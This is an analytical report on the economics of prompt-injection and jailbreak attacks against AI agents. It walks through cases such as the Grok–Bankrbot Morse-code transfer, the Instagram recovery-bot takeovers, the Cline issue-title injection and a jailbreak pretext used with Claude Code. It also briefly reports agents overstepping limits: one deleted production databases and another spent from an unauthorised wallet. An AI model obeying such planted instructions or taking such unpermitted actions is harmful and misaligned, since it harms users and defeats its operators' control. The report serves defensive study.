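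Website owners promote themselves in much the same way. Of the 1,521 reputation instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, 1,040 promoted content or products, and 542 told models to cite a page as a source. All 542 came from just two websites, so a single owner can make a practice look much more common than it is.

Academics have tried it too. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints, papers posted online before a journal or conference accepts them, with lead authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, in white or tiny text, told AI reviewers to praise the paper. One author defended this as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. But a request for praise exploits those reviewers' carelessness without exposing it. A trap would ask for a harmless word that would reveal AI use, as many of the bot-detecting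 instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection do.

Job applicants have carried out the CV attack that the UK cyber agency described as a hypothetical. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions promoting job candidates on 23 websites. The true number is probably much higher, because most people send their CVs privately to employers, where web crawlers can't reach them. Some employers plant their own instructions in application forms to catch candidates who let an AI agent apply for them.

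The author wants a publication and the applicant wants an interview, and if the attack works, each gets it through the usual process. None of these people needs to hide from a bank or sell anything to a criminal, and they risk little. An applicant whose trick fails, for example, may lose a job they probably would not have got anyway.

### Criminals, states and the market for jailbreaks

The phishing emails that Barracuda found and the payment pages that Zscaler found show that criminals plant instructions for AI systems. It is less certain how organised these criminals are. Forcepoint, a security company, ran its own search for injections and found the same templates on several websites. Forcepoint's researchers took this as a sign of organised tooling, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated,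 coordinated campaign. Shared wording is weak evidence of a criminal group, because unconnected marketers can install the same free plugin and site owners can copy each other's headers.

The better-documented language attacks by serious attackers are on the AI tools they use themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The group split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it worked for a security company doing defensive tests. The criminals behind the Cairn campaigns of August and September 2026 told their models much the same story. In both cases, the jailbreak took little effort and was the first step towards an ordinary break-in, and the victims' own AI systems were not involved.

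Anthropic could report the state group because the group used Anthropic's servers. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't need to jailbreak a hosted one, and no developer can notice what it does. Reports from developers therefore reveal more about attackers who need the best commercial models than about states in general.

Jailbroken models are also sold, though the market works differently from the one for phone exploits. *Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) studied 212 criminal services built on language models. Some ran models without safeguards, while others sent customers' requests to well-known commercial models along with a jailbreak. The researchers recovered 182 of these jailbreak prompts. The services date from 2023, so the study is better evidence of how sellers operate than of what they offer now.

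Selling the wording of a jailbreak is difficult. A buyer who has seen it can copy it for others, the developer may block it the next day, and hobbyists give similar ones away. A seller who keeps the wording on a server and charges for access can prevent copying and replace the jailbreak when it stops working. Customers then pay mainly for convenience. Competition from open models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, also limits what sellers can charge. That may be why nobody publicly offers millions for a jailbreak, as Crowdfense does for a way into an iPhone.

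### Why most possible attacks never happen

Cheap attacks have clearly brought in new people, but most are marketers, pranksters and website owners. If misleading an AI agent costs so little, we would expect far more theft than we see. Security economists faced a similar puzzle about ordinary internet users fifteen years ago.

People chose bad passwords, ignored warnings and didn't update their software, yet fewer than 5% had an account hijacked in a year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argued that security advice imagines the wrong attacker. It describes a determined enemy who studies one person and exploits that person's weakest point. With two billion people online, there could never be enough attackers to go round. Someone who attacks for money at that scale picks one method and tries it on a crowd, so what matters is whether the method pays on average:

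expected profit = chance that no outside check stops the fraud × total expected gain from everyone attacked − cost of the attack

An outside check might be a bank that notices an odd transfer and cancels it. The attacker's total expected gain is each person's chance of falling for the attack times what the attacker would get from that person, summed over everyone targeted.

Their best-known example is using a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, an attacker gets into one account for every million people tried. Any other attacker using the same method gets into the same account. If 100 attackers split the $100 in it, each earns $1 for every million people tried.

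A careless owner is safe because the effort most other people make keeps the whole attack unprofitable, which Florêncio and Herley call free-riding. Even large numbers of careless people can be safe if they are careless in different ways. This protection disappears when an attacker can cheaply identify the careless or has a reason to pursue one person in particular. Florêncio and Herley exclude spies and people with personal grudges from their model.

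Criminals may also ignore a workable attack because an easier one is available. In 2010, researchers found a way to make European card terminals accept a stolen card without its PIN. But the same terminals accepted American cards, which had no such protection, so thieves had little reason to use the new attack.

Some attackers do choose their victims individually. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly grows with the number of targets, such as spam, from those that need work on each target. An attacker who does this work reaches far fewer people, so each has to be worth more than average. That rules out most people, because wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. The attacker also has to be able to tell who is worth the effort.

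Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out what happens when the attacker can't see this. A target is viable if attacking it brings in money. Let d be the share of targets that are viable, G the net gain from a viable one and C the cost wasted on any other. Attacking everyone pays only if:

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of targets are viable, an attacker profits only if each success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. As viable targets get rarer, a sensible attacker tries only the most likely ones. In some cases, when viable targets become ten times rarer, the attacker finds one-thousandth as many.

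Sending letters from supposed Nigerian princes costs scammers almost nothing, but persuading each person who replies takes a lot of work, which is wasted if that person becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd letter puts off many sceptics who would have answered a believable one, so the scammer can spend time on the few people most likely to send money.

Even a successful break-in may be worth very little, because access is hard to turn into cash. Herley (2016) explains in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need money mules, people who receive a stolen sum and send it on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. The number of mules therefore limits how much thieves can cash out, however many passwords they have, and stolen bank logins sell for less than 1% of the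 money in the accounts.

Other kinds of access were just as cheap. Criminals could buy control of infected computers for $100 to $180 per thousand, or less than 20 cents each. In 2010, the owners of a network that sent a third of the world's spam apparently earned only $2.7 million from it. These figures are old and mostly describe home users. The later growth of ransomware, whose victims pay the attacker directly, shows that a new way of collecting money can make old weaknesses much more valuable.

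### What holds the thieves back?

For language attacks, the same reasoning suggests several explanations. Success may be too rare, cashing out may be too hard, other frauds may pay better, or the attacks may be happening where nobody has looked.

Low success rates certainly reduce the return. Suppose AI systems read an attacker's planted text a million times. Say that 5% of those systems are able to make payments, that 0.6% of these obey (the rate for closed models in the summary tests), and that 10% of the resulting payments get past confirmation screens and fraud checks:

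1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.006 × 0.10 = 30 payments

At $20 each, the attacker makes $600. Apart from the 0.6%, these numbers are invented, but they show how quickly a series of modest obstacles eliminates nearly all of a million chances. If better fraud checks let through 1% of payments instead of 10%, the attacker would make $60, even with no improvement in the model.

Yet rare success can't fully explain why theft is uncommon, because companies promoting themselves face the same models and keep trying. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 139 websites planted instructions to improve a reputation, compared with 10 that tried to steal data. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine asked only for the model's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which would be hard to sell. Both groups could write their text for almost nothing and put it on a page they controlled. The main differences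 are that the promoters get paid through normal business and don't expect to go to prison.

This pattern suggests that attackers are held back by the difficulty of cashing out, by fear of punishment, or by both, and the data can't separate the two. Google gives a similar explanation. It thinks criminals used to find indirect injection exotic and difficult, and that AI systems often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably even after an attacker had misled them. For example, an assistant that can only write summaries has no access to anything worth stealing and can't send data to an attacker.

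Competition from other crimes adds to the effect. A thief with some technical interest can direct AI agents to break into shops for about $50 each, and that access doesn't depend on how an assistant happens to respond that day. People are also still easy to deceive. The phishing emails that Barracuda found still carried bait for humans, which suggests that the senders expected to make money from people. As with the European card terminals, an attack can work and still have few users while an easier target is available.

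Undetected attacks are the hardest explanation to rule out. A scan of public pages can't find hostile text in private emails, shared documents or chat messages, where a business's AI agent is most likely to read it. A careful criminal could also show the text only to AI agents and send everyone else, including Common Crawl, a clean page. Victims may not notice either, because someone whose assistant recommends the wrong accounting software has no reason to suspect an attack.

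Still, for sites attempting theft to be as common on the public web as sites promoting themselves, the search would have to have missed about 93% of the sites attempting theft and none of the self-promoting ones. That is possible, since thieves have more reason to hide, but theft is also harder to overlook than a biased recommendation because people complain when their accounts are emptied. The evidence therefore favours poor returns over hidden attacks as the main reason so few attempts at theft were found on web pages. For email and private documents, there is too little evidence to judge.

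Poor returns may not last. In Herley's account, attackers need money mules because bank transfers can be reversed. Cryptocurrency payments generally can't be, so an attacker who gets an agent to pay that way, as the pages Zscaler found tried to do, needs no mule. Google expects injections to become more numerous and sophisticated, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and criminals are using AI to cut their costs.

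## How much have language attacks cost their victims?

Reported losses from language attacks have been small so far, as one would expect if the attacks pay criminals poorly. In one of the clearest thefts, in May 2026, an attacker got two connected bots to send about $175,000 in cryptocurrency, then reportedly returned most of it. Other cases look larger, but words may not have caused the loss, the attacker may have been unable to sell what the agent handed over, or there may have been no attacker.

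### Trading agents that gave money away

Most of the cases with a known monetary loss involve AI agents that handle cryptocurrency. These agents can make payments without a bank's approval, and anyone can look up the transfer afterwards on a public ledger.

The May theft involved Grok, a chatbot that answers questions in public on the social network X, and Bankrbot, a bot that trades cryptocurrency for X users. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. Whoever controls the account controls the wallet, so a public reply from Grok could work as an order to spend.

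According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a digital membership card, which reportedly expanded the wallet's power to make transfers. The attacker then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass it to Bankrbot. The message ordered a transfer of 3 billion DRB tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out. Neither step looked wrong by itself, since Grok was translating a message and Bankrbot was following orders from an account authorized to give them.

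OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that 80% of the money was returned after someone identified and contacted the attacker. ThreatCluster only summarises other outlets, but TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* also says that most of the money was reportedly returned. If the 80% figure is right, the net loss was $30,000 to $40,000.

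This attacker had used a public account that people could trace, and a more careful thief might have kept everything. It is also unclear who lost money. The wallet belonged to Grok's account, not to any employee, and the AI Incident Database lists holders of DRB among the victims, presumably because a large sale would push down the price.

A larger loss, in February 2026, was mostly a mistake. A stranger asked Lobstar Wilde, an agent that trades cryptocurrency and jokes with people online, for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent's owner, writing as pashpashpash, describes what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent bought about $300 worth of a token named after it, intending to send that amount, but it checked its balance only after the purchase and sent everything in the wallet. Most of the tokens had been a gift from the token's creator, and the agent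 had lost its record of the gift in a restart.

Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent 53M LOBSTAR* values the transfer at $441,788 on paper, which is the number of tokens times their latest price. The agent had held about 5% of all the tokens in existence, and selling that much of a small currency drives its price down. The recipient sold part of the gift for about $40,000. The story, which the agent's owner calls made up, persuaded the agent to give about $300, and the agent's own error made the gift more than a thousand times larger.

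The cause of an older loss is disputed. In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent a stranger 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000. The agent's account posted that it "got baited", according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*. The maintainer denied that anyone had tricked the agent and blamed unauthorised access to its dashboard, the control panel for instructing it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* likewise describes an attacker who allegedly got into the dashboard and queued two fraudulent prompts.

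The maintainer has an interest in defending the agent, but the agent's post is poor evidence too, since it seems to have understated the loss as 30 ether. If the maintainer is right, this was a technical exploit in which the attacker broke into a control panel and typed what an operator might have typed. In that case, training the model to resist hostile text would not have helped. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the team paused the dashboard and moved its keys, which fits the maintainer's explanation.

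### A support bot that handed over accounts

The case with the most victims involved Instagram accounts, not cryptocurrency. In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that people locked out of Instagram could use to recover their accounts. Instructions for abusing it spread on Telegram on May 31. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address, and the assistant then sends a password reset code to that address. The attack took a few minutes of chat and required software to disguise where the request came from.

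Hackers used the method to post pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's old account and a senior US Space Force official's account. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* also lists the cosmetics chain Sephora as a victim. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give the total as 20,225 people and say the breach began on April 17, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it.

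Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls its count an upper bound because some of the people who reset passwords this way may have owned the accounts. Meta doesn't know what personal information the intruders saw, if any, but they could have read private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth.

The official notices don't include a figure for financial losses. The hackers claimed that the short account names they took were worth more than $500,000, but nobody has confirmed this. That would average about $25 for each of the 20,225 accounts, though a few sought-after names probably make up nearly all of the value. Anyone can see which account names are short, so these attackers could pick out valuable targets in advance. The careless majority that Florêncio and Herley describe is safe only when attackers can't do that.

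Accounts differ on whether this was a language attack. Meta told Nebraska that the support tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code failed to check whether the new email address belonged to the account. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared the attack to deceiving a human support worker. The repair supports Meta's explanation, because a program that compares two email addresses will stop the attack however persuasively someone asks, and no amount of training could make a chatbot as reliable at the same job. Still, the attackers got in by asking, so someone totaling the losses from conversations with AI systems would want to include this case.

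Meta switched the tool off, cancelled the reset links and required affected users to verify their identity and choose new passwords. It promised to repair the check before restoring the tool and to review similar recovery systems. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, a spokesman announced on a Monday that Meta had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day. The users bore the loss, and only those without a second login check, such as a texted code, were exposed.

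### A coding agent and a public message

Programmers on the website GitHub report problems with a project by posting public messages called issues. Cline, an AI coding tool, had an agent that sorted incoming issues. The agent had permission to run commands and edit files, and anyone with a free GitHub account could trigger it by posting an issue. The researcher Adnan Khan discovered that an attacker could take control of the agent through an issue's title. He got no reply from Cline and published his findings on February 9, 2026.

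Eight days later, somebody released a tampered version of Cline. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that an unauthorised person had obtained the key for publishing new versions. For about eight hours, anyone who installed the tool also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to one public issue with a prompt injection in its title.

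The attack therefore started with words and continued as an ordinary theft of credentials. The attacker needed only the time to write the issue, and Khan had already published much of the discovery. Cline withdrew the false version. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* points out that Cline's security notice described an unauthorised publication of low severity. Outside researchers, not Cline, connected the release with prompt injection.

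There is no published figure for the money lost, although cleaning up costs something. If 2,000 people (an invented number) had installed the false version and each had spent half an hour removing it, at $150 an hour, the bill would have been $150,000, as much as the lower estimate of what the Grok attacker took. An incident with no stolen money can therefore cost as much as a theft that made headlines, but the cost is spread across the victims in small amounts that nobody adds up.

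The same method still worked elsewhere months later. In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed a flaw it called GitLost in GitHub's system for running agents. Hidden instructions in a public issue could make an agent post the contents of private projects in a public comment. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed use of the flaw by criminals.

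### Demonstrations without victims

Researchers carried out most of the well-known language attacks to prove that they were possible, as with GitLost but not Cline. In the paper behind the Schneier on Security essay on the promptware kill chain, Oleg Brodt, Bruce Schneier and two colleagues review 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026 and record how many of the chain's seven stages each one reached. They call the cases "prominent" or "documented" and give no rule for choosing them.

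| Period | Cases | Reached four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 22 |

The total is "at least twenty-one" in the paper's abstract but 15 in its introduction, and 15 matches the count for the last period alone. A case-by-case count gives 22. No case reached more than five stages.

According to the paper's references, 34 of the 36 cases come from researchers or security companies, and Johann Rehberger alone published 12 of them. Another was a newspaper's test of ChatGPT's search tool, and the reference for it also mentions a cryptocurrency theft but gives no amount. The trend towards longer attacks is therefore good evidence of what skilled people can do with AI products, but much weaker evidence of what criminals do, because researchers have good reason to demonstrate more elaborate attacks than last year's,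 while thieves have no reason to do more than it takes to get the money.

The remaining case is Freysa, which the paper calls a heist and the first real financial impact of promptware. Freysa was an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, in a game where people paid to try to talk it into releasing the money. In November 2024, attempt number 482 won $47,000. The players knew the rules, so this wasn't harm in the usual sense, but it does give a monetary value for persuasion of about $98 in prize money per message. Players who paid less than that on average would have come out ahead as a group.

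EchoLeak, another of the 36, was a serious flaw with no known loss. In June 2025, Aim Security reported that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, and Aim reported it before any known abuse. Severity scores measure what an attacker could do, so they can't be used as estimates of loss. In another case, researchers paid $5 for an expired web address that Salesforce's agent software still trusted, and they could have used it to extract customer records.

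In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe an even cheaper attack that their company, Blue41, tested on a bank with more than 20 million customers. Blue41 sent a customer €0.02 with instructions hidden in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant could deliver a phishing message inside the bank's own app. Reaching 10,000 customers this way would cost €200. If one customer in 1,000 fell for it, the attacker would spend €20 per victim.

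Blue41 sells protection for AI agents and published the case to advertise its work, so it may have overstated the danger. The bank might also have noticed thousands of identical tiny payments. Even so, the test probably prevented more harm than any of the thefts above caused, and a record of losses wouldn't include it.

### A survey with no losses in it

Surveys suggest that incidents are far more common than news reports imply. In September 2026, the email security company IRONSCALES commissioned a poll of 501 IT and security leaders at American companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 77% said an AI agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57% had a confirmed case.

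The company's chief executive, Eyal Benishti, told Hinton that an AI tool merely summarising a phishing email would count as an incident. Such a tool may be doing its job, and the reader might recognise the fraud from the summary. Summarising or acting on a malicious email was the most common type of incident, reported by 42% of the companies that had an incident.

The second most common type, at 41%, was a phishing attempt in which the attacker used an AI tool. The target may have been a person rather than an AI system, in which case it wasn't a language attack. "Misleading" is also a broad term, since it covers an honest mistake in a document that an agent later used.

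About a third of the companies with an incident said that an AI tool had exposed sensitive information, and a similar share said that one had wrongly started a payment, a system change or another process. Hinton calculates that each group makes up about a quarter of all the companies surveyed. These figures include suspected cases, and an agent can leak a file or pay the wrong bill without an attacker, so they are better treated as an upper limit on successful attacks in the sample than as an estimate.

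IRONSCALES also sells AI-powered email security, and the report's first recommendation is to buy such protection. This gives the company a reason to prefer a definition that produces a high number, though it doesn't make the answers false. Benishti acknowledged that the survey has no data on financial losses or stolen accounts.

The loss in the Grok case is a poor basis for estimating what the surveyed companies lost. The case became news because the sum was large, while many of the survey's incidents may have cost nothing. If 57% of the 501 companies had a confirmed case, that is about 286 companies. Their total loss would be about $50 million if each lost $175,000, the value of the Grok transfer, but only $28,600 if the average loss were $100.

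Insurers' records would be a better source, because a claim has an amount. At the insurer Resilience, phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud made up 85% of losses in the first half of 2026, according to Hinton. But that figure doesn't separate losses caused by deceiving employees from those caused by deceiving AI agents, and these kinds of fraud were familiar before companies had agents.

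Unlike the survey, incident databases describe specific events, but their entries rest on few sources. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Grok theft cites two news reports, and its entry on AIXBT qualifies nearly every important fact with "alleged" or "purported". That caution is sensible, but two such entries can't establish what happened, let alone how often it happens. The OECD's monitor labels its summary of the Grok case as AI-generated. Neither database will include losses that companies keep quiet.

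### Losses that belong in other columns

Some expensive accidents caused by AI agents look like language attacks. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS, along with their backups, in nine seconds. Salangsang (2026) stresses in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that there was no attack. The agent had a credential with too many permissions and broke its safety rules.

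OpenAI reported a milder example from June. A research model needed cryptocurrency to test a trading app and, after failing to get free tokens, spent some from a wallet it had no permission to use. Grigera Naón (2026) notes in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that the tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. Someone who read only the headline could easily think the incident was comparable to the Grok theft.

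These accidents matter to anyone who deploys an agent, and giving the agent fewer permissions limits the damage from both accidents and attacks. But attackers don't cause these accidents, so they aren't evidence of what an attack costs or earns, and making attacks more expensive wouldn't have protected PocketOS.

Attacks that use AI against other targets can distort the total much more. Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) describes how criminals used AI tools to steal the details of 185,000 payment cards from outside payment companies, though its title could describe a jailbreak. The theft belongs with the Cairn campaigns, in which AI agents hacked ordinary software.

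Salangsang also cites an FBI figure of $893 million for reported American losses to AI-enabled fraud last year. In most such fraud, AI helps a criminal deceive a person. The engineering company Arup lost $25.6 million this way, in a fraud where everyone but the victim was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. Each language attack described above cost less than a fiftieth of what Arup lost.

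### Can anyone estimate the total?

Cases with a published monetary value can be added up. The first column of figures below gives the largest published value for each case. The second counts only losses that language plausibly caused and the victim did not recover.

| Case | Attacker's outlay | Largest figure | Stricter figure | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | A membership card and a post | $200,000 | $30,000 to $40,000 | Grok's wallet; possibly other holders of DRB |
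| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | A post | $441,788 | About $300 | The agent's owner |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | A break-in at its control panel | $106,200 | None, if the maintainer is right | The AIXBT project |
| Instagram, April to May 2026 | A chat with a support bot | $500,000 (hackers' claim) | Unknown | Up to 20,225 users |
| Cline, February 2026 | A public message | Unknown | Unknown | People who installed the false version |
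| Freysa, November 2024 | Paid messages | $47,000 | None (a game) | Players who lost |

The largest figures for victims' losses from language attacks add up to about $1.3 million, and the stricter ones to between $30,000 and $40,000. The FBI's figure for AI-enabled fraud is almost 700 times the larger sum, so a total that included it would consist almost entirely of losses from something other than language attacks.

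Both sums cover only a few cases that became public, so neither estimates what language attacks have cost the world. The Instagram and Cline cases probably affected the most ordinary people, but they add nothing to the stricter total because nobody has estimated their losses in money. The sums do support the narrower claim that the thefts outsiders can check have been worth hundreds of thousands of dollars at most, even before corrections. None of these records shows a theft in the millions that began with a deceived AI system.

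Most cases with a known dollar loss involve cryptocurrency, largely because its ledgers are public. If a company's AI purchasing agent paid a false invoice for $200,000, the only record might be in the company's accounts. In the IRONSCALES survey, three in ten of the companies using agents let them reach finance, billing, procurement or payment systems, so such losses are possible, but nobody outside those companies can tell how common they are.

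Official breach notices reveal little about losses. Maine's notice for Meta records the number of people affected and the dates, but not what anyone lost, and it describes the breach only as "Other". A researcher searching such notices for AI systems that outsiders had manipulated would have to know about the case already. American breach notices also concern personal information, so an agent that pays a thief without exposing anyone's data may never appear in one.

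Companies can describe a language attack accurately without revealing its cause. Meta reported a software bug and Cline an unauthorised publication, and both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Language attacks often succeed because of a missing check or an excessive permission, so the company can describe the event as an ordinary technical failure. Conversely, Brodt and colleagues cite AIXBT as an example of cryptocurrency theft by promptware, although the maintainer blames a break-in.

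Shared labels may slowly improve the records of these attacks. In October 2026, MITRE, a non-profit, added indirect prompt injection to its widely used catalogue of attack methods. Investigators who follow the catalogue can now classify these incidents consistently. To estimate losses, they would also have to record how much money victims lost, recovered and spent on the clean-up, which they can do only for attacks that someone noticed.

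## How much should a defender spend?

Recorded losses suggest that most companies should spend very little on preventing language attacks. If a company estimates a 2% chance each year of losing $175,000, the value of the Grok transfer, its expected loss is $3,500 a year. By the best-known rule in security economics, it should spend at most about $1,300 a year on prevention, which buys less than nine hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. Under this rule, the 2% stays fixed, but thieves try more often when an attack gets cheaper.

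### The 37% ceiling

A firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) derives this rule for a firm that protects one set of information, such as a customer list. The expected loss is the chance that someone attacks, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the damage it would do. Spending on security lowers the chance of success, but no finite sum brings the risk to zero. Each extra dollar also helps less than the one before, so past a certain point the firm would spend more than it saves.

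Where that point lies depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. In one of the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, every additional sum of a given size cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. If E is the expected loss before any spending, z is the amount spent and k measures how effective the spending is, then:

total cost = z + E × e^(−kz)

The total is lowest when:

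z = ln(kE) / k

As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(kE)/(kE). The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when kE is about 2.7. When kE is below 1, the firm should spend nothing.

The table shows the best level of spending for a firm with an expected loss of $100,000.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $27,900 | $14,400 |
| $25,000 | $36,800 | $36,100 |
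| $60,000 | $12,500 | $86,600 |
| $70,000 | Nothing | $100,000 |

The firm spends the most on protection when it is moderately priced. Gordon and Loeb similarly concluded that a firm may do better to concentrate on moderately vulnerable information, because extremely vulnerable information can cost too much to protect.

The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb taught, later presented 37% as a general limit. Gordon and Loeb's proof covers only two families of functions, and under looser conditions the best spending can reach 100% of the expected loss. For example, a firm should be willing to pay $99,000 for a repair that eliminates a $100,000 expected loss. Some repairs to AI products are like this. Meta's support assistant needed a program to compare two email addresses, and a partial version would not have worked.

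Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so a developer can't use their rule to decide how much to spend on preventing a jailbreak that might help someone build a biological weapon.

The bigger problem for language attacks is that Gordon and Loeb's model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, so a firm can make attacks less likely to succeed but not less frequent. If most criminals stay away from AI agents because the returns are poor, the number of attacks depends on what an attack costs and earns. A defence that makes attacking unprofitable could then be worth much more than the model implies. A company could also face far more attacks simply because attacking became cheaper.

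### Letting the attacker respond

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the other responds after seeing it. The defender pays for testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching for a flaw.

Both sides are looking for the same flaw. The defender finds it at a rate of m per day (or any other unit of time), so an m of 0.05 means an average wait of 20 days. The attacker buys a units of effort in advance at a cost of c each, and every unit adds r to the attacker's daily rate of discovery. The attacker gets nothing if the defender finds the flaw first. Otherwise, the attacker gains v a day and the defender loses L a day until the defender ends the compromise, which happens at a rate of μ per day, or after 1/μ days on average.

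When two searches run at constant rates, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined rate:

chance of compromise = ra / (ra + m)

The attacker's expected profit is the value of a compromise times the chance of achieving one, minus the cost of the effort:

expected profit = (v/μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca

An attacker who has not yet spent anything can work out whether to start. The first small amount of effort raises the chance of compromise by about r/m per unit, and a compromise is worth v/μ, so effort initially brings in vr/(mμ) per unit. Further effort brings in less, because an attacker who is already likely to win has less to gain from searching harder. If the first unit doesn't cover its cost, none will. Attacking therefore stops paying when vr/(mμ) is no more than c, which is the same as:

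mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c

θ is the deterrence threshold. A defender can reach it by finding flaws faster, ending compromises faster or doing some of each, because only the product of the two rates matters. If the attacker's cost falls to a hundredth of what it was, the product has to be a hundred times as large.

Below the threshold, the attacker adds effort until the last unit only just pays for itself. Working that out and putting it back into the first formula gives:

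chance of compromise = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

Because of the square root, a defender who is only a quarter of the way to the threshold has already reduced the chance of compromise to 50%.

Going the rest of the way may not be worth the money. Suppose the speed of repair is fixed and the defender can buy only a higher rate of discovery. The expected loss is L/μ times the chance of compromise, and it falls more and more slowly as m rises. Just before the threshold, another unit of m would prevent a loss of L/(2θ). Full deterrence is therefore worth buying only if:

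cost of one unit of discovery rate ≤ Lc / (2vr)

The attacker's cost, c, appears both on the right-hand side of this condition and in the threshold. When attacks get cheaper, deterring them requires more testing, but the highest price worth paying for each unit falls. Companies may therefore give up on deterrence at the same time as the number of attackers grows.

### When an attack becomes a hundred times cheaper

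The inputs in this example are invented. A hijacked agent would earn an attacker $500 a day and cost the company $5,000 a day. Each unit of the attacker's effort adds 0.02 to the daily rate of discovery. The company takes two days on average to end a compromise, so μ is 0.5, and its existing testing gives an m of 0.05. Raising m by one unit would cost $10,000. Both the spending and the losses are for a single flaw.

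If effort costs the attacker $1,000 per unit, a search that takes an average of one day costs $50,000. The threshold θ is 500 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.01, and dividing by μ gives a required m of 0.02. The company's m of 0.05 already exceeds this, so a rational attacker stays away.

If effort costs $10 per unit, the same search costs $500. The required m rises to 2, which means finding each flaw within half a day on average. Full deterrence would be worth buying at up to $2,500 per unit of discovery rate, but the company has to pay $10,000. These are its options:

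| Choice | Discovery rate (m) | Chance of compromise | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.05 | 84% | $0 | $8,419 | $8,419 |
| Cheapest overall | 0.125 | 75% | $750 | $7,500 | $8,250 |
| Full deterrence | 2 | 0% | $19,500 | $0 | $19,500 |

Even with the best amount of testing, the company faces a 75% chance of compromise, and the extra testing saves only $169 compared with changing nothing. The attacker also responds by buying about 19 units of effort instead of 13 to keep up. A company that judged its defences by the amount of hostile activity in its logs would conclude that the new testing had made things worse, even though the chance of compromise had fallen.

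Faster repair would help much more. If the company kept m at 0.05 but ended compromises within half a day instead of two days, the chance of compromise would fall from 84% to 68% and each compromise would last a quarter as long. The expected loss would drop from $8,419 to $1,709, so the company could pay up to about $6,700 for the improvement. Similarly, in one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, a defender who could pay for faster repair had the same 58% chance of compromise as one who could pay only for discovery, but the expected time under compromise was less than half as long.

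Repair can't begin until someone notices the attack. Meta didn't discover the Instagram takeovers until more than six weeks after they began, and once it knew, it could simply switch the assistant off. In a case like that, spending on alarms that detect unusual behaviour may do more good than spending on a stronger model.

### Where the game is too simple

The game has one attacker, but a public AI product has many. If a company's m is 0.125 and an attacker's rate of discovery is 0.02, the attacker finds the flaw first about 14% of the time. If ten such attackers search independently, one of them finds it before the company does about 62% of the time.

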